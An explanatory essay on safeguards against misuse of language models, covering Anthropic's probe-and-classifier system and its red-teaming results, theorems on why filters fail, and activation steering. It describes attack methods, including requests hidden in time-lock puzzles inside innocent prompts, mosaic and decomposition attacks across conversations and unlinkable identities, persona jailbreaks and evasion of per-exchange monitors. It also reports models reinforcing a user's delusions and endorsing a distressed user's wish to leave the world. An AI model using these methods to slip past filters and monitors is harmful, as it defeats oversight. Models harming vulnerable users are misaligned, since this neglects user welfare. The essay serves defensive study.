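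$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where z̄_t is the averaged score before σ is applied and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A passage that the probe scores as harmless gets almost no weight, so the probe pays no penalty for leaving the opening paragraph alone. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets most of the weight, and training corrects it strongly. This suits a system in which one alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

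The probe missed around 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming. That was nearly as good as the larger separate classifier, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. One possible reason is that a model must work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, and the probe can detect some of that processing. However, the tests were static and used attacks by people who had never faced the probe. The researchers also chose how to weight the two scores using the same data on which they reported the result, although they found that equal weights did almost as well.

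The final system, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange and uses its score to select about 5.5% of them for a separate exchange classifier. For those, it combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier and compares the result with a threshold.

### Refusals and computing costs

The table gives Anthropic's figures for four systems. The first row shows a later rebuild of the 2025 design, with one classifier for prompts and one for answers. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts, as explained below, and are not Anthropic's.

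| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
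| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% by running it on real traffic throughout December 2025 and recording what it would have blocked. The rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which would be a fall of almost seven-eighths, but the older figure was an increase over what the model already refused, for different classifiers and at a different time. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less traffic than the final system does.

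The drop in compute is much larger and easier to accept. The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier used. When checking every exchange takes so little compute, a developer has little reason to leave some unchecked.

### How little two vulnerabilities establish

The red-teaming counts are weak evidence of steady progress. The rate fell from 18.7 vulnerabilities per million queries to 5.1, but the exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities and the final system's on one.

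If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number that testers find follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the probability of finding exactly k is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. A 95% interval for μ leaves out values so high that two or fewer vulnerabilities would be surprising, and values so low that two or more would be. Its ends are the solutions of

$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\tfrac{\mu^2}{2}\right)=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu \approx 7.22, \qquad 1-e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu \approx 0.24$$

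Dividing by 226,000 queries gives a plausible range of 1.1 to 32 per million. The top of that range is about 30 times the bottom, and it matches the top of the range for the 2025 design.

Together, the two systems had 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, and about a quarter of those queries went to the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that it is harder to break.

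Taken together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the 2025 design, they would have such a small share of the vulnerabilities by chance only about 4.5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break as a group, but we can't use these counts to rank them against each other.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the queries aren't independent and a few talented participants may find most of the vulnerabilities discovered. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the cascade and the final system, giving participants sample questions with their grading checklists, raising the top reward to $35,000 and replacing half of the target questions. Most of these changes helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be somewhat better than the comparison suggests. The 2025 design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7,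 whereas the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little, because the classifiers provide most of the resistance to attacks.

Attack times have the same problem. Against the 2025 design, participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, and they estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. Against the exchange classifier they found one, which took 100 hours. The longer time is encouraging, but one attack is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

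Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts to break the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. By the rule of three, zero successes in 198,000 attempts gives an upper limit of about 15 successes per million attempts.

The cascade shows why even that limit deserves caution. In 569,000 queries, its bounty programme produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions, which by the same rule puts the rate below about five per million. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the limit applies only to the bounty hunters' methods. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart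 CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but the headline result for the final version comes from the bounty programme alone.

### What a flag means

Even with a refusal rate of 0.05%, the likelihood that a user flagged by the classifiers is dangerous depends mostly on how rare dangerous users are.

Suppose that people have a million exchanges with the model. At 0.05%, the classifiers flag about 500. Suppose further that ten of the million are truly harmful and that the classifiers catch all ten. Then

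$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{10}{500} = 2\%$$

and the other 490 flags, or 98% of them, are false. The classifiers have still done very well, since they let through 99.95% of the harmless exchanges. There are simply so many harmless exchanges that a tiny fraction of them outnumbers all the harmful ones. The figure of ten is only an illustration. With 100 harmful exchanges in the million, all of them caught, a fifth of the flags would be correct.

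Wrongly flagging 490 in a million exchanges may be acceptable for blocking answers, but it is plainly too many for accusing people, because staff who closed an account at every flag would be wrong 49 times out of 50. If false flags occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 harmless exchanges would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once.

Repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. Under the same assumption, the chance that this user would collect ten or more is below one in a billion. But false flags are concentrated among people whose honest work resembles the forbidden kind, and a toxicologist could well collect ten in a morning. Staff can use the number of flags to decide which users to investigate, and they then need to find out who those users are.

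### Attackers with patience and expertise

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had defeated deployed classifiers with an automated attack. The attack took several hundred thousand queries and triggered many flags. The institute concluded that filters that judge a single exchange need to be backed by monitoring across many exchanges.

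Their conclusion is practical because the attack takes several hundred thousand queries, about as many as all the participants in one of Anthropic's bounty campaigns sent between them. A classifier that looks at one exchange at a time doesn't take earlier flags into account. Software that counts flags for each account could raise the alarm early, and staff could then close the account. Such an attack is therefore much harder to carry out against a company that watches for it than against the classifiers alone. The institute's success also confirms that the classifiers are not guaranteed to stop every attack.

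Two months earlier, in December 2025, the institute had published a more favourable result. Its experts still found universal jailbreaks, but the time they needed had risen about 40-fold between model generations. A rise of that size turns 15 minutes of work into ten hours, which deters people who are merely curious and gives the developer more time to notice an attack. The comparison covers whole generations of models, so it can't show how much of the gain came from classifiers and how much from better safety training.

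Classifiers have made universal jailbreaks take much more effort to find, but well-equipped attackers can still find them. How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. The amateur that Sharma and colleagues had in mind lacks the skills of a government institute, though he may not need them if someone who has them publishes a working method.

### From weapons to hacking

Anthropic has since extended the approach to cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to separate. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to the security news outlet SC Media, the model's safeguards first screen its internal activations and then apply a classifier, the same two stages as in the January paper. When the safeguards flag a request about hacking, the system blocks it or passes it to a less capable model.

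Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A jailbreak technique also prompted the US government to impose export controls, and customers lost access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored it around the start of July with a new classifier that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases", though that figure covers only this one known technique.

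After the relaunch, Anthropic explained what the cybersecurity classifiers should block. The classifiers sort requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include breaking into a network to test it, which both criminals and security professionals do. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, tend to be defensive. Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

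Anthropic says that honest and criminal requests in the high-risk group differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier can't determine either from one exchange, so Anthropic blocks the whole group for now. It also blocks a large share of the low-risk requests and some benign ones, as what it calls a safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With a wider margin, fewer dangerous requests get through, but more system administrators have harmless questions refused.

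Anthropic has moved this boundary more than once. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the change let through little that was harmful, most of the earlier blocks must have been false positives, as one would expect from the base-rate calculation. Anthropic again chose a wide margin on cybersecurity for the next model, Fable 5.1, because that model was better at hacking. Its classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

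The system card for Fable 5.1 adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity. The term comes from a draft scale that Anthropic published with the cybersecurity categories. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each step is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily criminals can find it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

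A scale like this is more useful than arguing about whether something is a "real" jailbreak. It also makes clear that Anthropic's statement about critical jailbreaks doesn't rule out less severe ones, or critical ones that nobody has reported.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes Fable's wider release to its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In most Claude applications, queries flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and those flagged by the biology safeguards go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. A false flag is therefore less disruptive, so Anthropic can use stricter classifiers than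 it could if every flag ended the conversation.

Anthropic no longer relies only on judging each exchange as it happens. It lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as layers of defence alongside the classifiers. By default, customers who use Fable models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which lets it look for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. For businesses that can't accept their prompts staying on another company's servers, Anthropic is preparing a version in which automated monitoring runs on records in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can keep using Fable 5.2 with no data retained.

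## Mathematical limits on filtering prompts and answers

Several groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can be perfect, whatever its design. Under those assumptions, further work would not perfect even Anthropic's classifiers, which now need much less computing power than before and are probably harder to beat. Real systems meet only some of the assumptions, so the assumptions need as much attention as the conclusions.

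### Filters with less computing power than the model

Guardrail models are usually small because they have to check every prompt and answer while users wait. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that the small size of these models can leave a gap in protection that no amount of training closes.

In this setup, a filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. It must let through nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything. Its designers may try prompts on the model while they train the filter, but the filter can't see inside the model. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts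 from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that its maker can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a set amount of computation. In the best-known design, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two large primes p and q to get n, picks a starting number r, and asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

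where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To find it, the solver squares r, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on, t times. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker, who knows p and q, can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is far smaller.

For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver knows n = 77 but not its factors, and has to square ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the solver needs billions of steps and the maker a few thousand. Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades.

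Ball and colleagues hide such a puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. When a program writes a prompt, random numbers determine each next word. The attacker replaces these numbers with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution, both processed to look random. The prompt might read like an ordinary request for a poem. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter can also recover the numbers, but without time to solve the puzzle it can't distinguish them from random ones, so it can't block these prompts without blocking innocent ones about as often.

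### Whether the worst case is realistic

The theorem establishes only that such a model exists, and someone would have to build it to look for puzzles in its prompts. Ball and colleagues admit that it is contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that anyone who filters a model without access to its internals needs a filter that works for any model. This is a good answer to a regulator who hopes to certify a filter without examining the model, but a weaker one to a developer, who can study the particular model they need to protect.

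The theorem may also require the model to have far more computing power than the filter. For a model that runs for about t steps, the formal theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model running for a trillion steps could defeat filters limited to much less than a million steps. The proof doesn't clearly apply to a guardrail with a tenth of the model's computing power. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as much to safety as to capability, which goes further than the theorem.

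In their small experiments, 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts got past one small guardrail model and 79% got past another. With simple encodings, the rates were 66–88% and 78–92%, respectively. A short program could undo these encodings, but not a time-lock puzzle. The experiments therefore show that these two guardrails were weak, but don't test whether a better guardrail of the same size could have blocked the prompts.

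Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that another team, inspired by the theorem, exploited the same kind of gap in deployed products, including Google's Gemini. The theorem is therefore relevant to real systems, even if its worst case is not a real system. The article's claim that the results should hold for any filter-based system is too broad, because the main theorem concerns fast filters without access to the model's internals.

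### Stronger filters and filters that read answers

A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle, so the main theorem would no longer apply, but running it would roughly double the computation required. Ball and colleagues add that the developer would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and that a filter that was both capable and trustworthy could replace the model.

Other versions of the theorem apply even to filters more powerful than the model. In these, the attacker encrypts the request so that only the model has the key to read it. These versions rely on a weaker cryptographic assumption, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker, as it might if someone had planted a backdoor in it.

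Checking the answers is a more practical remedy. In the main proof, the model answers the hidden request openly, so a second filter could block a dangerous answer even if the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about filtering answers, which assumes a "harmfulness oracle", a measure of an answer's eventual harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They construct a model and a measure for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

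Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain customers. The harm might become apparent only after the company follows the plan. This makes complex advice hard to filter, but Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A phishing message, for instance, has to make sense to its victim straight away, so a filter can usually interpret it too.

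The filter could also reword every prompt, which should scramble the hidden numbers. The attack would then work only if the numbers were hidden in a way that survives rewording. Ball and colleagues show that some watermarking schemes would make this possible, but note that no known scheme withstands every edit.

They conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals. The probe in Anthropic's latest classifiers has this access, so the theorem does not apply to it. The probe may still fail to recognise a harmful request.

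### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request can make the answer worse, which gives some protection even when the filter fails. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as a share of the model's usual performance:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{usual score} - \text{score under the jailbreak}}{\text{usual score}}$$

By this measure, the two disguises that Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4 cost the model 56% and 34% of its performance.

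Newer models lose much less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and tested the models on five sets of science questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. This is partly because stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%, and it got at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier on every guarded model tested.

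These figures may slightly understate the attacker's loss. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and counted only the best score, which a person who doesn't know the right answers couldn't do. The losses were also larger on questions that need more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a task for agents. Still, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe, which seems right given how quickly the loss has shrunk.

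### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Safety training usually makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it completely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a long enough prompt can still bring the behaviour out, however rare training has made it.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Before the model reads any prompt, the ill-behaved source has a small weight α. Each sentence of the prompt that is more typical of the ill-behaved source raises its weight, much as evidence raises a probability in Bayes' theorem. If each sentence adds β to the logarithm of the odds, then after n sentences

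$$\text{odds of ill-behaved text} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1. The odds of the behaviour are about even after 14 sentences, because ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, and they pass 99 to 1 after 19. If further training made the behaviour another million times rarer, the attacker would need only about 14 more sentences. Wolf and colleagues show that a protective system prompt has the same weakness, because it lengthens the prompt the attacker needs by only a finite amount.

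The proof requires the two sources to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. The prompt must also fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, but 19 sentences would fit easily in any current model's window.

The more doubtful assumption is that a safety-trained model behaves like such a mixture. Wolf and colleagues found some support for it in Meta's LLaMA models, but those date from 2023. A model that becomes more cautious as a prompt becomes more suspicious wouldn't fit the formula well. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, and a separate filter might well detect a prompt full of sentences typical of bad behaviour.

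### Judging a text by what it does

Checking a text for banned phrases is easier than judging what it means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that when the text is a program, no filter can judge its meaning in every case.

Suppose a filter must block programs that delete a user's files, and the model writes one that deletes the files only after a long calculation finishes. To judge every such program correctly, the filter would have to determine whether its calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, which makes the problem undecidable. Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues use, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

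Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because answers have limited length and computers have limited memory. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out exactly when it does apply. If a model can produce every possible finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because the forbidden answers form a finite list. But no single algorithm can produce a correct filter for every maximum length.

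Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument that does cover short answers. If a user can tell the model to put its answer into a secret code, any innocent-looking answer might be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter must either allow every answer or block them all. But the proof allows any code, including those a user could construct only by already knowing the forbidden answer, so it overstates what attackers can do.

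The file-deleting program is much easier to stop while it is running. Software that watches it can wait until it tries to delete a file and then block the deletion, without having to predict whether the calculation will finish. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if the policy names the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it. Real sandboxes may not meet those conditions. And if the harm lies in a text that a person reads, the monitor has to judge the text before delivering it, which brings back the original problem.

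### A secret recipe from permitted questions

Even if a filter judged every answer perfectly, a user could still obtain a forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues show that the user can ask for permitted pieces of it in separate conversations and then combine them, a method they call a mosaic prompt.

Suppose a restaurant's assistant must not reveal the recipe for a sauce but may answer questions about allergies and nutrition. It tells one customer that the sauce contains only oil, vinegar, honey and tomato purée. In other conversations, it says that 100 grams of the sauce contain 10 grams of fat, 1 gram of acetic acid and 14 grams of sugar.

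Assume that only the oil contains fat and that it is pure fat, so there are 10 grams of oil. Only the vinegar contains acetic acid, at 5%, so there are 20 grams of vinegar. That leaves 70 grams of honey and purée. If honey is 80% sugar and the purée 10%, then

$$h + p = 70, \qquad 0.8h + 0.1p = 14 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 10,\ p = 60$$

The customer now has the recipe, although it never appeared in any answer. A more powerful filter wouldn't have helped, because each answer was harmless on its own and useful to someone with an allergy or diabetes. The restaurant could refuse all such questions, but then those customers wouldn't get the information they need.

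The customer did need to know some chemistry and arithmetic. An attacker who lacks the equivalent skills may be able to get them from a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), using 300 requests for programs containing a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, did the difficult but harmless part, and the open model Llama 2 70B did the easy but harmful part. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. With Mistral 7B as the weaker model, the combination succeeded 50% of the time, though Mistral 7B already managed 24% alone.

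Jones and colleagues used invented tasks and had GPT-4 judge the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be explained by lenient grading.

Later experiments suggest that the problem persists in newer models. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split 253 harmful tasks for agents into about six steps each. Three guardrail models, given one step at a time, rated about 97% of the steps harmless, and leading agents refused far less often than when given the whole task. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) didn't need even pieces of the forbidden answer. They trained open models on a guarded model's answers to harmless questions in neighbouring fields. On dangerous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between the original open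 model and an unrestricted leading one.

### Monitoring that remembers earlier requests

The restaurant could keep a record of each customer's questions and stop answering when the replies together came close to giving away the recipe. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues for this kind of monitoring across conversations. In one of its examples, people who got remote jobs under false identities used models to write cover letters and answer interview questions, and each request looked like an ordinary applicant's.

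But if four friends ask one question each, the restaurant's records look just as they would if four unconnected customers had asked. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem. A monitor can stop the attack if it can tell which requests belong together. If attackers use identities that it can't link, the monitor's success depends on how honest users behave. It can treat new accounts as suspicious if honest users return under familiar ones, but if honest users also arrive under new accounts, it can't block the attackers without blocking honest users too. If attackers can retry and learn from each refusal, the monitor fails even when honest users keep familiar accounts.

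Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same kind of help that the attackers wanted, and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users. On types of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time, and always by the second. The paper suggests linking identities more reliably, making new ones expensive, or controlling what users can do with the answers, none of which a better classifier would do.

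### Filters that make misuse costly

Together, the theorems rule out a filter that needs little computation and works perfectly for every model and every policy. They don't set a minimum error rate for a particular filter on a particular model. Amer and colleagues point out that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden answer while rarely blocking a permitted one, although no general method exists for finding it.

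Attackers don't keep to a fixed pattern, so Amer and colleagues also give a lower limit on the expected harm from each use of a model. It is the share of uses that come from attackers, times the attackers' success rate, times the least harm a successful attack does. If a filter cuts the success rate from 50% to 0.5%, this limit falls a hundredfold. A developer could reasonably accept the remaining risk if each success does little damage, but not if a single success could help someone make a biological weapon.

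## Steering a model by changing its internal activations

A filter can stop a model's answer, but it leaves the model unchanged. Steering changes the model's activations while it runs, to make a trait such as caution or flattery stronger or weaker. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, only reads those activations.

### Making and adding a steering vector

Researchers collect examples with the trait and examples without it, and record the model's activations on each at a chosen layer. Each recording is a list of several thousand numbers. The steering vector v is the average of the first group minus the average of the second:

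$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}$$

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) build their vectors from pairs of multiple-choice examples. The examples in each pair share a question and differ only in the answer letter, so most of what the model computes about the question cancels out.

When the model runs, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

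$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α weakens the trait. Lee, Padhi and colleagues note in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) that weak steering may have no effect and strong steering can make the text incoherent.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the trait is a tendency to refuse. Two refusals give the activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two compliant answers give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 4). With α = 0.5, the software adds (1.5, 2) to every activation, so the compliant (1, 2) becomes (2.5, 4), halfway to the refusal at (4, 6). But it also moves (4, 6), which was already a refusal, to (5.5, 8).

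Plain steering affects harmless requests in the same way. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model, it refused to name two countries that use the euro.

### Steering only past a threshold

Lee and colleagues' remedy is conditional steering. They make a second vector, c, from prompts on a particular subject and prompts on other subjects. The software adds the refusal vector only if the model's activations point closely enough in the direction of c:

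$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If c is (1, 0) and the threshold θ is 0.7, an activation of (4, 3) has a similarity to c of 4/5 = 0.8, so the software steers it. An activation of (1, 2) has a similarity of about 0.45, so the software does not steer it.

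A developer can combine several condition vectors into rules such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or adult content". An automated search picks the layer and the threshold, and Lee and colleagues report that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat. The small Qwen model answered the question about the euro when steered conditionally, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

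Activation capping uses the trait itself as the condition. If the activations contain too little of the trait, the software raises them to a minimum τ:

$$h' = h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

For this formula, v must have length 1, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v. For h = (1, 2), it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If τ is 5, the projection is 2.8 too low, so the software adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to h.

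| Activation | Projection | After plain steering, α = 0.5 | After capping at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | (2.5, 4) | (2.68, 4.24) |
| (4, 6) | 7.2 | (5.5, 8) | (4, 6) |

Capping leaves the second activation alone because its projection is already above the minimum.

### The Assistant Axis

In 2025, a team that included Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, which software uses to produce the two groups of examples. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait such as flattery, or monitor the projection of the model's activations onto it to see whether further training has changed the model's character.

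In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the whole character of the helpful assistant. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each character, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it is fully playing a character.

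The researchers then had other AI models play users in long conversations. The models mostly stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusions about having awakened it, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Neither user was attempting a jailbreak, so a filter that looks for jailbreaks would not have caught these conversations.

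To prevent this drift, Lu and colleagues capped the activations along the axis. They tried several thresholds and groups of layers, and capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 worked best. They set the threshold, τ, at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recordings, which is roughly the average for ordinary assistant answers. When they replayed the conversations with the cap, Qwen stopped reinforcing the delusions and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

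They also tested the cap on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character who would help with a harmful request. Without the cap, these jailbreaks got harmful answers from the three models 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kind of request without a character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved a few scores.

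This is a good result for a change that takes so little compute, but many jailbreaks still work. A 60% reduction from a success rate between 65.3% and 88.5% leaves between 26% and 35%. The figure may also somewhat overstate the cap's effect, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and ability tests. The jailbreaks came from an earlier dataset, so their writers had not adapted them to the cap. A determined attacker would probably do better, given how well adaptive attackers did against the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The jailbreaks also relied on changing the model's character, which the cap resists, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks that use codes or split a request into pieces.

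### A minimum projection and harmful answers

If the software works, capping guarantees that the projection leaving a capped layer is at least τ for any prompt. It does not guarantee harmless answers, because the link between the projection and harmful answers is only statistical.

To measure how strong the link is, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a character, recorded its position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39–0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Models very rarely gave harmful answers near the assistant end. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

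A single direction can't capture that difference, and Lu and colleagues say their assumption that a single straight line represents the assistant is probably flawed. They add that the weights may encode some aspects of the assistant that never appear as a direction in the activations.

The threshold also depends on the examples used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tested the published settings for Qwen in other languages and found that thresholds set in English do not transfer. If the model's normal position in a language is below the English minimum, the cap will alter ordinary answers. If it is well above that minimum, the model can drift further before the cap takes effect. A developer would therefore need to recalibrate the threshold for each language, and perhaps for other changes in context that nobody has tested yet.

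### Variation from one input to the next

A steering vector that works on average can fail on particular inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that for some concepts, accidental patterns in the examples strongly affected how well steering worked on each input. For example, if most of the answers with the trait were option A, the vector would partly steer the model towards choosing A. Many vectors worked well on new prompts, but for several concepts, reasonable changes in the wording made steering fail.

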